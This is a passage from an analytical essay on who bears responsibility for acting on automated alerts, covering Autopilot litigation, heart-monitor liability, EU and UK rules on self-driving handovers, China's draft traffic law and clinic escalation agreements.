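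The comparison with a car that has no driver assistance also leaves out how such assistance may change people's behavior. The driver of an ordinary car who bends down to look for a phone knows that nothing else is steering. If Autopilot made McGee more willing to look away, Tesla added to the danger and can reasonably be asked to offset it. The evidence that it did is fairly thin. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, admitted that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

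Tesla's argument about causation seems stronger to me than its argument about design. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. Still, McGee had already had one strikeout on that trip. If that strikeout had locked him out of Autopilot until he got home, he would have been steering for himself when he dropped the phone. I think he would probably have been more careful, but nobody can be sure, and a reasonable jury could have gone either way.

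The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that a company has committed neither if it followed industry standards, kept working on its warnings and was less at fault than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court in 2025 rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

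Even if the appeals court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the whole $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters apply it to Tesla's own $42.57 million, which would allow $127.7 million and cut Tesla's total to about $170 million. They also argue that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of Tesla's compensatory damages, which would cut the total to about $85 million.

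Neither reduction would affect the finding that Tesla was partly at fault, which matters more for the question of who must act on an alert. In the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash, as both sides agreed. But Tesla had three months of ignored alerts on record, and only Tesla could have changed what happened after the next one. I would hold the driver responsible for watching the road, and the company responsible for continuing to rely on an alert it had good reason to know wasn't working.

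One verdict can't determine how courts will treat other cases, and companies often settle before a jury decides. Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Some places have laws that shift liability when a Level 3 car takes over the driving, but a Level 2 driver never hands over that task.

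### When the product is a heart monitor

American law holds the maker of a medical monitor to a different standard from the doctor who prescribes it. A doctor can often defend a decision by showing that other doctors do the same. For a manufacturer, industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive, according to Simon and Kesselheim's *Physician and Device Manufacturer Tort Liability for Remote Patient Monitoring Devices*. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

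There are three kinds of defect. A device has a *manufacturing defect* if it differs from its own design, as when a pacemaker leaves the factory without a chip it needs. It has a *design defect* if it is unreasonably dangerous even when built correctly. The third kind is a *failure to warn*, where the manufacturer did not adequately warn of the risks, and for this kind strict liability and negligence are effectively the same.

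FDA's 2023 warning letter to iRhythm shows how these would apply to a missing alert. iRhythm called the limit on how many events its patch could transmit a design feature, which makes a manufacturing defect hard to argue because the patches worked as designed. A patient's family would more likely claim that the design was defective, since the patch gave no sign that it had stopped transmitting, or that iRhythm had failed to warn about the limit. FDA also objected that iRhythm marketed the patch for high-risk patients, although it was cleared only for people who were not in critical care and did not need real-time monitoring. As with Autopilot, the company had encouraged people to expect more than the product could do.

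The *learned intermediary* rule would be an obstacle to the warning claim. When a doctor prescribes a device, the manufacturer generally needs to warn only the doctor, who must then explain the risks to the patient. The idea is that the doctor understands the device and knows the patient. So it might not matter in court that iRhythm didn't tell patients about the limit, if it had told their doctors clearly enough.

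This rule makes sense for risks that a doctor can explain in advance, but it works badly when a monitor stops transmitting. A doctor may know that the patch has a limit of 500 events but not that a particular patient reached it yesterday. Only the company's system can detect that, so warning the doctor at the time of prescription is a poor substitute for an alert when transmission stops. The rule also doesn't apply when people buy a monitor without a prescription. Simon and Kesselheim give the example of the BioSticker, a patch that measures heart and breathing rates. It originally required a prescription, but an emergency authorisation during the Covid-19 pandemic allowed over-the-counter sales, and from then on the warnings had to reach the patient directly.

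A manufacturer may avoid a lawsuit altogether through *federal pre-emption*, where federal law overrides state law, because most injury claims rest on state law. If FDA has approved a high-risk device through premarket approval, its most demanding process, a patient usually can't ask a state court to impose safety requirements that differ from FDA's. The patient can still bring a "parallel" claim that the manufacturer broke a state-law duty matching FDA's requirements, but federal courts disagree about what counts as parallel.

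Most monitors reach the market through 510(k) clearance, a less demanding route in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance gives the manufacturer much less protection from lawsuits. The FDA cleared the Zio AT this way, so pre-emption would probably not block a design or warning claim against iRhythm.

As a result, patients have the fewest legal rights against the makers of the devices that FDA examined most closely. The reason is that experts have already weighed the risks and benefits, and a jury that sees one injured patient may weigh them badly. But some alert failures appear only during years of ordinary use, after premarket approval. If FDA does not catch them, pre-emption can leave nobody to pay for the harm.

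Even without pre-emption, the family would have to prove causation. In the worst case described in the letter, the doctor heard about a fatal rhythm eight days late. If the rhythm killed the patient within minutes, even a timely alert might not have saved them. The family would have a better case if the patch had failed to transmit earlier, less dangerous episodes that a doctor could have treated.

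### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Union will soon make it easier to sue the companies behind monitoring software. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules will still cover earlier products, so both sets of rules will apply for years.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. In the United States, whether software is a product is still an open question. Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, if it comes from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update while the product is still under the company's control. For example, a heart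 monitor vendor could be liable for an update that makes the software miss rhythms it used to detect.

Under one provision that is especially relevant to alerts, a court deciding whether a product is defective must take into account any failure to fulfil its purpose if that whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm. A missed alert is not always a defect, since no model catches every dangerous rhythm and the court must also consider other circumstances, including what safety people are entitled to expect. But a vendor would find it harder to argue that a monitor worked as designed if the design let it stop sending alerts without any notice.

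The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the rules make this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut these presumptions. These rules would have helped the *Benavides* plaintiffs, who needed an outside researcher to recover the car's data.

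The directive also keeps an older European rule that treats bystanders very differently than Florida law does. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the third party's role does not reduce the company's liability to the victim. A bystander in Angulo's position could claim full compensation from the carmaker, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. The sums would probably be much smaller than in Florida, since national courts set the amounts and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. The injured person's own fault, however, can still reduce or remove the company's liability.

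## The view that the monitored person is responsible

Reducing an injured person's compensation because of their own fault makes sense only if people have some duty to look after themselves. Someone who holds the monitored person responsible thinks this duty includes acting on alerts about one's own heart, blood sugar or driving.

The main reason to hold the monitored person responsible is that they bear the risk. Drugs that help prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, for example, can also cause bleeding. Two well-informed adults can weigh those dangers differently, and neither needs a doctor's permission to do so. The monitored person is also there when the alert sounds, even if the clinic is closed, and knows things that no sensor records, such as whether they feel faint.

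Patients can monitor themselves well when they have a clear routine. 9to5Mac's *New study highlights Apple Watch's role in AFib monitoring after treatment* describes a trial at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London with people who had undergone ablation for atrial fibrillation. Patients' own ECG checks picked up more recurrences, and the researchers linked the checks to fewer unplanned hospital stays.

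If the alert goes to someone else, that person learns about the wearer's body, habits or thoughts, and may start to interfere. A man whose wife gets a message whenever his blood sugar drops may be safer, but he has lost some independence. It's less clear how much people mind the loss of privacy. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, classified 6,514 Reddit posts and found that about 32% were about human oversight and under 2% about personally identifiable information. But some of the communities they studied are for clinicians, and strangers' worries about hospital software are weak evidence of what a wearer would want a relative to know.

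### What the instructions ask of the wearer

With most consumer devices, the wearer is responsible for acting by default because nobody else receives the alert. Companies ask very different things of the wearer. Apple's *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature Instructions for Use* covers a smartwatch feature that checks the pulse for signs of atrial fibrillation. Apple also offers notifications about possible high blood pressure. People with diabetes wear Dexcom's G7, a continuous glucose monitor with a small sensor under the skin, to track their blood sugar.

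| | Apple rhythm notification | Apple blood pressure notification | Dexcom G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the alert comes | After several irregular pulse readings | After a pattern over 30 days | For an urgent low, about 20 minutes ahead |
| What the wearer should do | Discuss it with a doctor | Measure with a cuff for 7 days and raise it at the next appointment | Decide on treatment, and use a blood glucose meter if the reading doesn't match the symptoms |
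| Who should not use it | Under-22s and people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | Under-22s, pregnant women and people already diagnosed with high blood pressure | Under-2s, people on dialysis and the critically ill |

When the watch features raise an alert, Apple asks the user to do little more than talk to a doctor, and someone who does so three weeks later has done roughly what Apple asked. A Dexcom wearer may have 20 minutes to act and must also choose the treatment, because Dexcom designed the G7 to replace finger-prick tests in treatment decisions.

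Apple's disclaimers are mostly about what the watch will miss. Apple warns that the rhythm feature is "not constantly looking for AFib" and that the absence of a notification guarantees nothing. Fitbit gives nearly the same warning about its own devices. Apple's warning is accurate. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Apple's algorithm analysed one minute of pulse every two hours, and more often after an irregular reading. Apple writes in its user guide that the watch "is not a medical device", but it calls the software a "mobile medical application" in the instructions for the rhythm feature. A wearer could reasonably be unsure how seriously to take a notification.

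Dexcom's glucose monitors are meant to guide treatment decisions, so the company can't disclaim that use. Instead, it warns wearers about the many things that can stop an alert. They must keep the phone charged, close by and connected by Bluetooth, and check compatibility before updating it, because an automatic update can shut down the app. With headphones connected, alerts sound only in the headphones. The Silence All setting mutes nearly every alert for up to six hours, including the urgent one for very low glucose. Dexcom's *Safety Information* warns that failure to follow the instructions may result in "you missing a severe hypoglycemia", a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

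This view is partly fair. Only the wearer can charge the phone, and someone who silences an alert has made a choice. But falling asleep with headphones connected is an ordinary mistake, and Dexcom foresaw it. If the phone's software allows it, also sounding the alert through the speaker would protect people better than a warning in the manual.

### What wearers do after an alert

The Apple Heart Study, which Apple funded, is the best-known study of the question. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*. They recruited 419,297 people who reported no atrial fibrillation and monitored them for a median of 117 days. The watch notified 2,161 of them, or 0.52%. The researchers offered those people a remote consultation with a doctor and an ECG patch to wear for up to a week.

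Only 450 people, about 21% of those notified, sent back a patch with usable data. The patches showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of these people. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and people put on the patch an average of 13 days after the notification, so the other notifications weren't necessarily wrong. When the watch notified someone again while they were wearing the patch, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at the same moment 84% of the time.

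Among people who returned a survey after 90 days, 57% had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study. Stanford Medicine (2019) reports 76% when the study's own telehealth provider is included. Only 1,376 of the 2,161 people returned the survey, and if none of the others contacted an outside provider, the share who did falls from 57% to 36%. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing a doctor helped these people.

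Even fewer people acted in a more recent Japanese study. Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026), in *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, followed people aged 60 or over with high blood pressure who used a home blood pressure monitor with a built-in ECG. The app displayed "possible atrial fibrillation" and advised the user to consult a physician, but nobody followed up with those who didn't. Of 1,700 people who received at least one alert, 399 (23.5%) visited a healthcare facility because of an alert within three months. Among the 175 who gave a usable date, the median delay was 28 days.

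Staying at home looks less careless given how often the alerts were wrong. Cardiologists who read the recordings confirmed atrial fibrillation in only 220 of the 1,700 people, about 13%. Kakei and colleagues accept that staying at home may have been partly reasonable, particularly after a single alert. People seem to have used the information they had. The odds of a visit were about twice as high after alerts on two consecutive days, and about half as high if the person had felt no palpitations on the day of the alert.

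Palpitations are a poor guide, though. In the Dutch smartwatch trial summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026), the atrial fibrillation detected often caused no symptoms. In the Japanese study, 105 of the 220 people with confirmed atrial fibrillation still had no diagnosis from their own doctors after a year, but the true number may be lower because 44 of the 220 did not answer the final questionnaire. The cardiologists read the recordings after the three months were over, and their findings were not passed on. A participant who ignored a "possible" finding therefore had much less information than the researchers eventually had.

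Wearers can also get conflicting advice. In the study reported in *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, the app prompted participants with possible atrial fibrillation to contact a healthcare professional, but the researchers had advised them to act only if their symptoms warranted it. It would be unfair to blame a participant for following either instruction.

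It is also unclear whether everyone should do what the app advises. Johnson and colleagues calculate that if 0.8% of the world's 560 million or so users received a notification and each then wore an ECG patch for a week, clinics would have 31 million days of recordings to analyse. Many of these people would be young and at such low risk of stroke that drugs to prevent clots would not help them. Johnson and colleagues think health services could probably make better use of the monitoring on patients who have a clinical reason for it. A wearer who follows the app's advice may therefore use up a test that someone else needs more.

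*The Heartline Experience* describes a study of 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over that used health education and points-based rewards, in addition to the notification, to encourage people to see a doctor after an alert. A company that leaves follow-up to the wearer could do the same, or at least send a reminder.

### Who patients think is watching

Many patients find monitoring reassuring, but often because they think someone else is responsible. *Patients' and Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of Remote Monitoring* surveyed 175 people with implanted defibrillators, of whom 101 described the advantages and disadvantages in their own words. The main advantage they described was feeling safe, and several said they could live a more normal life knowing that someone was watching over them. Some wrongly believed they were being watched in real time, 24 hours a day.

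*The illusion of immediacy* describes a similar "reassuring effect" among people with heart monitors under the skin, although the monitor could not prevent another stroke or faint. *Patients' Information Needs Related to a Monitoring Implant for Heart Failure* reports interviews with French patients who sent their weight and blood pressure to a monitoring centre every day. One did not know who received the readings but trusted the system because a nurse had phoned after the patient went away for a few days and left the equipment at home. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* likewise found that reassurance depended on patients' confidence that someone was attending to the data.

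These patients were partly right, since a clinic or hospital did look at their data, though not always immediately. In a German survey by Hillmann, Hansen and colleagues (2023), *The patient perspective on remote monitoring of implantable cardiac devices*, 69.3% of 617 patients with monitored implants felt well informed, but a patient can feel well informed without knowing when staff read the alerts. A patient who expects a nurse to call has a good reason to wait, which is dangerous if the nurse is relying on the patient to make contact.

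Monitoring can also make people anxious. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* covers 86 people who contacted researchers after a device, usually a blood pressure cuff, notified them of an irregular heart rate. Only 5 of them had atrial fibrillation. Of the 76 whom the team assessed, about 34% had mild anxiety about the notifications and 8% had moderate anxiety, though on average the group's scores did not indicate an anxiety disorder. People who ignored their notifications were probably calmer, so these percentages likely overstate the anxiety among everyone who gets one.

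### Alerts to parents and friends

A person who can't always answer alerts can choose somebody who will. This extends the view, because the monitored person still decides who finds out. A parent decides for a small child.

The G7 is for people aged two and over, and a two-year-old can't judge when to drink juice, so in practice a parent has to act on the alerts. Dexcom lets the wearer's phone share readings with "followers" on other phones, but warns that followers' readings are always older than the wearer's and are not for treatment decisions. A parent at work who sees that a child at nursery has low glucose should phone someone who can check the child's own display, rather than work out an insulin dose from the follower app.

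Chatbot companies now offer something similar for mental distress. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes parental controls that link a parent's ChatGPT account to a teenager's. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent, who can't read the conversations. (Threats to other people may lead to a police referral instead.)

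In May 2026 OpenAI began to offer adults a version called Trusted Contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no chat details.

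OpenAI asks the contact to check in, listen and help the person find further support. The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes the sentence "You're not responsible for keeping them safe", and OpenAI adds that the feature is not an emergency service. This reassurance is kind, and fewer people might volunteer without it. It also distinguishes a trusted contact from the caregiver with a seizure bracelet, who Simon and Kesselheim thought could be liable for not responding.

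If the company is not an emergency service and the friend is not responsible, responsibility falls back on the user, who is the person in crisis. The reviewers know the most about the danger because they can read the conversation, while the friend knows only that suicide came up. The friend may also be asleep, and with one contact per account there is no second person to try. Trusted Contact is probably better than alerting no one, but the reviewers should not stop worrying just because the message has gone out.

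### People who cannot answer

This view is hardest to defend when the monitored person can't or won't respond. Severe low blood sugar can leave a person confused or unconscious, so the wearer may be least able to act on the alert when it is most urgent. Ventricular tachycardia can make a patient faint. A suicidal user may not want help, and can remove a trusted contact at any time. Dexcom's urgent low alert sounds even on a muted phone, unless the wearer has turned on Silence All, but a heavy sleeper may not hear it.

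A defender of the view can reply that these cases only call for exceptions. Most adults who get a notification about their blood pressure are awake, competent and in no immediate danger. Sending all their alerts to a clinic or a relative to protect a few would deprive the rest of their privacy and independence. Adults can also plan while they are well, by making the alerts louder or choosing a follower who receives them too. Someone who knows they sleep through alarms and makes no arrangement bears some responsibility for missing an alert.

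This reply works well for high blood pressure and most atrial fibrillation notifications, where the wearer usually has days or weeks to think. It works much less well for severe low blood sugar or a suicidal crisis, because the danger itself takes away the person's ability or will to respond. These exceptions include many of the alerts that matter most. Planning ahead also requires having someone to name. OpenAI cites social connection as one of the most important protections against suicide, so the users at greatest risk may have nobody to name. For them, someone else needs to be made responsible for responding before the alert arrives.

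## The view that duties should be divided in advance by rule

On this view, a rule should specify who must act at each stage and what transfers that duty to someone else, because nobody is best placed to act at every moment. The patient may be unconscious, the nurse may be at home, and the company may know about a fault but be unable to reach anyone in time. In a Level 3 car, the best-placed party can change within seconds. While the car drives itself, its maker controls what happens and the person behind the wheel may be watching a film. Half a minute later, that person may be the only one who can steer around an obstacle.

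The best argument for such a rule is that people need to know their duties before anything goes wrong. Courts usually decide what counted as reasonable care afterwards, when everyone knows which alert mattered. That doesn't help a driver wondering whether it is safe to look away, or a technician wondering whether a voicemail is enough. Writing the rule also exposes gaps, since a clinic that has to record who reads alerts on Sundays will notice if nobody does.

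### The user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the clearest model. Part 2, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, creates a role called the *user-in-charge*, a person in an authorised self-driving car who could control it but is not doing so because the self-driving feature is on.

Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. Someone else must answer for the driving, so every authorised car needs an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the carmaker or the software developer. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists the penalties, including fines and the loss of its authorisation, that this entity can face if the car breaks traffic rules or stops being safe.

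The user keeps the duties that the software can't take over. They must hold a licence, stay awake and sober, and remain in the driving seat. They may use the car's built-in screen but not a phone. They also commit an offence if they switch on the self-driving feature when any careful user could see that the car was in a dangerous state.

When a self-driving car needs the user to drive, it issues a transition demand, which starts a *transition period*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* sets out the conditions that regulators must impose, as far as reasonably practicable. Anyone who might legally be the user must be able to perceive the demand, and the period must be long enough for them to prepare. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, and then signal again. If nobody has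 taken over by then, the car must handle that safely.

Under section 48, the user loses the immunity once the period has ended. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or where the car stands after the user has chosen to leave it. It doesn't protect a user who has tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

### A crash on either side of the deadline

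Suppose a woman is watching a film while her car drives along a motorway at 70 miles per hour. The car detects roadworks and issues a transition demand. The Act doesn't fix the length of the transition period, so assume it is 10 seconds, in which the car covers about 313 metres.

| Time after the demand | What happens | Is she immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The car, still driving itself, drifts out of its lane and hits a motorcyclist | Yes, even if she is still looking at the screen |
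| 9 seconds | She took over a second ago and hits the car in front, because her car had been following it too closely | Yes, if she drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have |
| 11 seconds | She has not responded, and the car drives on into the roadworks | Probably, because the car should have dealt safely with her silence |
| 15 seconds | She has not responded, the car has stopped in its lane as its authorisation allows, and a van hits it | No |

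In the third row, the woman has lost the basic immunity, but section 48 restores it if the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with a user who does not take over. So when the period ends, she has a duty to drive, but for a few seconds the company still has a duty to make sure that nothing terrible happens if she doesn't. This overlap is the best feature of the Act, because during a missed handover each side might assume that the other is in control.

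In the last row, the law treats her as the driver, but a prosecutor must still prove that what she actually did was an offence. A charge would seem fair if she had ignored the demand so that she could finish the film. If she had suffered a stroke, she could rely on the same defences as any driver who suddenly loses consciousness.

The exact time still matters. A user who claims the immunity must prove that the self-driving feature was on and that the period had not run out. The relevant time is when the act that would constitute the offence took place, so lawyers could argue over a swerve that began at 9.8 seconds and ended in a collision at 10.3. A user who says that the car did not deal safely with their failure to respond need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, which the prosecution must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt.

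Either way, much of the evidence will come from the car, as it did in *Benavides*. The British Act makes it a crime for a self-driving company to give false safety information or to destroy information to keep it from the authorities. That should help, though a user without access to the log will still find it hard to prove what happened in half a second.

The injured motorcyclist should not have to wait for a decision about who was responsible. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that since 2021, under an earlier Act, the insurer of a self-driving car has had to compensate people injured in an accident the car causes, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The firm also describes the user's immunity as covering loss and damage, but section 47 refers only to offences. Britain has therefore separated the three senses of "responsible". The transition demand determines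 who has the task, criminal law and the regulator deal with blame, and the insurer pays first.

### What Britain has still to decide

Most of this is not yet in operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in early 2026 that many of the Act's provisions, including those on liability, were not in force. The government must first write detailed regulations, and it invited evidence on them from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. On 9 March, *Regulating the future* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026) reported that the government had not yet responded to the evidence, and that the regulations must be in place before Britain allows privately owned self-driving cars on its roads.

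The questions show how much the Act leaves open. The Department for Transport asked whether the law should set a minimum transition period and, if so, how long it should be. It asked whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user, and whether every make of car should present it in the same way. It asked whether users-in-charge need special training or regular tests, and what evidence there is that people can safely resume driving after they have stopped paying attention.

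The Act's immunity and its exceptions depend on there being some length of time after which it is fair to expect a person to be driving again. Parliament settled the structure of the rule before anyone had decided how long that should be, and the rule could be generous or harsh depending on the answer.

### Regulation 157 and China's draft law

The UN's lane-keeping rule, Regulation 157, sets a minimum response time of 10 seconds, which has become an international benchmark. According to the Department for Transport, the car must give the driver at least that long to respond, with clear visual and audible warnings, before it starts bringing itself to a safe stop. But a newer draft UN regulation on automated driving, as the department described it in 2025, sets no minimum. Manufacturers would choose a period and justify it in their safety case, the documented argument that the car is safe.

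Regulation 157 is a technical standard, so it sets requirements for the car, while national law determines who can be prosecuted. The driver of a car that meets the standard could therefore face very different legal risks in different countries.

China is considering dividing duties differently in a draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law, which contains the country's first statutory chapter on self-driving cars. The draft went to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 25 August 2026. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first Level 3 cars are driving on public roads in designated areas. The public could comment on the draft until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Chinese laws normally go through three readings, so the text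 may still change.

Under the draft, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for any traffic violation that happens while the self-driving function is active. When the function is off, or if the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules apply. The provisions on crashes cover data collection, investigation and compulsory insurance, and don't make the carmaker pay for every injury. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, describes a broader shift than the draft makes, with the carmaker liable for crashes as well as violations while Level 3 is active.

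Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, defends the change in an interview with 刘 (2026), in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*. He argues that drivers should answer for their driving, and that looking for a driver's fault makes little sense when the system is driving. He adds that some people have trusted driver assistance too much and failed to take over in an emergency, so the law should clearly distinguish driver assistance from automated driving.

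The draft reverses the British burden of proof. 吴 (2026) explains in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* that a company that thinks a violation had nothing to do with the self-driving function must prove it. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, says in *自动驾驶写入法律意味着什么* (崔, 2026) that this puts pressure on the party with more control over the system and more information about it. Li Wenlong, another academic in the same article, expects carmakers to keep fuller records as a result, including the software version and the exchanges between car and driver. This seems better than Britain's arrangement, at least for disputes over what the car did, because the company holds the log and can check it far more easily than the user can.

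But the draft has no transition period. Responsibility depends on whether the function was active, a test that is simple to apply unless the function switches itself off. If a car hands back control half a second before it crosses a solid line, then on a literal reading the human was driving an ordinary car at the moment of the violation. In Britain, section 47 would protect that person, because the offence resulted from something the car did earlier and careful driving could not have prevented it. China's public security ministry has yet to write the detailed measures for handling violations, which could close this gap.

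Responsibility is just as unclear in the opposite case, where a driver ignores a request to take over and the function stays on. The company appears to remain answerable for as long as the car keeps moving. This gives the company a strong reason to build a car that stops safely, but gives the driver less reason to respond to the request.

### Saturday night at the heart clinic

No statute divides a heart patient's week in this way, so clinics and vendors have to do it themselves, and staffing limits what they can promise. The 2023 international consensus statement on remote monitoring of implanted heart devices, whose highlights Varma summarised, recommends at least three full-time staff for every 1,000 patients. Three people working 40 hours a week could cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, even if they worked one at a time and never took a holiday. They also have to phone patients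 and sort out equipment problems. Staffing at that level suits a clinic that reads alerts during working hours, so somebody has to decide what happens the rest of the time.

A written agreement can divide these duties in advance. The patient from the beginning is asleep at 2 a.m. with a patch on the chest and a dangerous rhythm. Under a hypothetical agreement between the clinic and the vendor, the vendor's technicians review any suspected ventricular tachycardia within 10 minutes and phone the cardiologist on call. If the cardiologist doesn't answer within 10 minutes, the technicians phone a second doctor. If that doctor doesn't answer within another 10 minutes, they phone the patient, and then an ambulance. Less urgent rhythms wait until the clinic opens.

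The times for these steps add up to half an hour before anyone tries to reach a patient who may die within minutes. Because the steps are written down, the clinic can see the problem and move the call to the patient to the top of the list. If everyone had relied on "notify the doctor promptly", they might not have discovered the delay until after a death.

The agreement also has to say when a task passes to the next person. Under the British Act, a car that issues a transition demand keeps driving until the user takes over or the time allowed runs out, and it must have a procedure for when the user doesn't respond. Similarly, under a good agreement, leaving a voicemail doesn't transfer the task. The technician keeps it until a doctor confirms taking it over, and contacts the next person on the list if no confirmation comes.

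An agreement also needs a separate rule for when the device sends no data. In iRhythm's case of the eight-day delay, the doctor had given a clear instruction, but it could only be followed once a recording had arrived. An agreement could require the vendor to phone the patient whenever a patch sends nothing for a set number of hours.

Such agreements are weaker than a statute. They don't release a doctor from the legal duty to have a reasonable system for following up results, and a court may decide that the agreed times were too slow. If a clinic misses its own deadline, the agreement can also be used as evidence against it. The patient depends on the arrangement most but may never see it, even though it may leave them to call for help themselves over the weekend.

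### People who cannot respond in time

A deadline ignores differences between people. A user-in-charge who is slow to understand the car's alert can lose immunity at the same moment as one who ignores it, even if the slower person was not careless and used the car as its maker intended. A clearer rule also makes it easier to blame someone who misses the deadline by a second.

The British Act partly provides for people who can't reliably take over driving. When regulators decide whether users can perceive a demand to take over, they must pay particular regard to users with disabilities. A demand that did not meet the authorisation requirements does not end the user's immunity. A person who can't reliably take over should travel as a passenger in the Act's other category of car, which is for journeys in which nobody inside has to be ready to drive. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys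 and respond to problems. Using such a car without that oversight is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies.

These safeguards help people whose difficulty is known in advance. They do less for an ordinary user who looks up from a film and needs a few more seconds than usual to make sense of the road. Experiments on how long drivers take can help set the period, but an average would be too short, since roughly half of users could be slower.

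A longer period also means that the car must drive safely for further. At 70 miles per hour, it travels about 940 metres in 30 seconds. It can do this when approaching a motorway exit that has been on its route for an hour, but may not be able to when a sensor fails or a lorry sheds its load. It would make sense to require long periods for handovers that the car can predict, and to rely on its ability to stop for the rest. The Department for Transport's question about different protocols for different scenarios allows for this approach.

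The heart patient has no equivalent of a safe stop, and a patient who has fainted cannot act, however clearly the agreement is worded. For each step, the people who write a clinic's agreement should check whether the danger could prevent the named person from acting and, if it could, also name someone else.

### Rules written for last year's software

A car's software can change overnight, but it takes years to change a statute. After officials test one version and authorise it for certain roads, an update may change how the car brakes or when it signals for help. The user may discover this only when the car does something unexpected. Similarly, if a vendor's update changes which heart rhythms trigger an alert, a clinic's written agreement will still describe the old behaviour.

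One reply is to base the rule on results. In Britain, the self-driving entity must make sure that the car can drive itself safely and legally throughout its life, whatever software it is running. If officials suspend or change a car's authorisation and the user could not reasonably have known, the user keeps the immunity. The government must still decide which updates need a fresh authorisation, and it asked for evidence on this as well. If every small fix needs one, companies will be slow to correct dangerous faults, but if no update does, the car will soon differ from the one that was originally tested.

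China's draft would let ministries assess the risks of self-driving functions and order a company to suspend one. The draft also leaves many details to later regulations. Lü Bin, a vice president of the Chinese self-driving company Mogo, told 崔 that this gives the technology room to develop. He has a commercial interest in that flexibility, but a statute probably could not list every handover correctly years ahead.

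Allchorne and colleagues, who are lawyers, would start with strict safety rules and review them as data comes in from real roads. They argue that tightening the rules only after accidents would damage public confidence and cost more. Starting strict is sensible when setting the length of a transition period, because officials can shorten it once they have evidence that users respond quickly. It helps less with a new kind of failure that nobody thought to write a rule for. The general duty to keep the car safe then has to cover that failure, and a court or regulator will again have to judge, after the event, what the company should have done.

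## The view that the AI should act by itself

The clinic's hypothetical agreement allowed half an hour of phone calls before anyone tried to reach the patient. That is too long if ventricular tachycardia turns into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood. The American Heart Association usually estimates that, without CPR, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% with each minute that passes before an electric shock, so no on-call rota is fast enough for someone who lives alone.

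The best argument for letting the machine act is that the human decision is the slowest step in responding to some dangers, so a system designed to wait for it will predictably let some people die. The argument holds even if a cardiologist has better judgement than the machine, as long as the machine does better than no response while the cardiologist is asleep.

### Devices that already do it

Implanted defibrillators have acted by themselves for decades. The device measures the time between heartbeats through a wire in the heart. If the heart beats faster than a rate the doctor has programmed, for long enough, the device checks whether the rhythm starts in the lower chambers. If it does, the device may first deliver a short burst of pacing, which often ends the fast rhythm painlessly. If that fails, it charges for several seconds, usually checks that the dangerous rhythm has continued,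 and delivers a shock. It then checks whether the shock worked and can repeat the treatment a fixed number of times.

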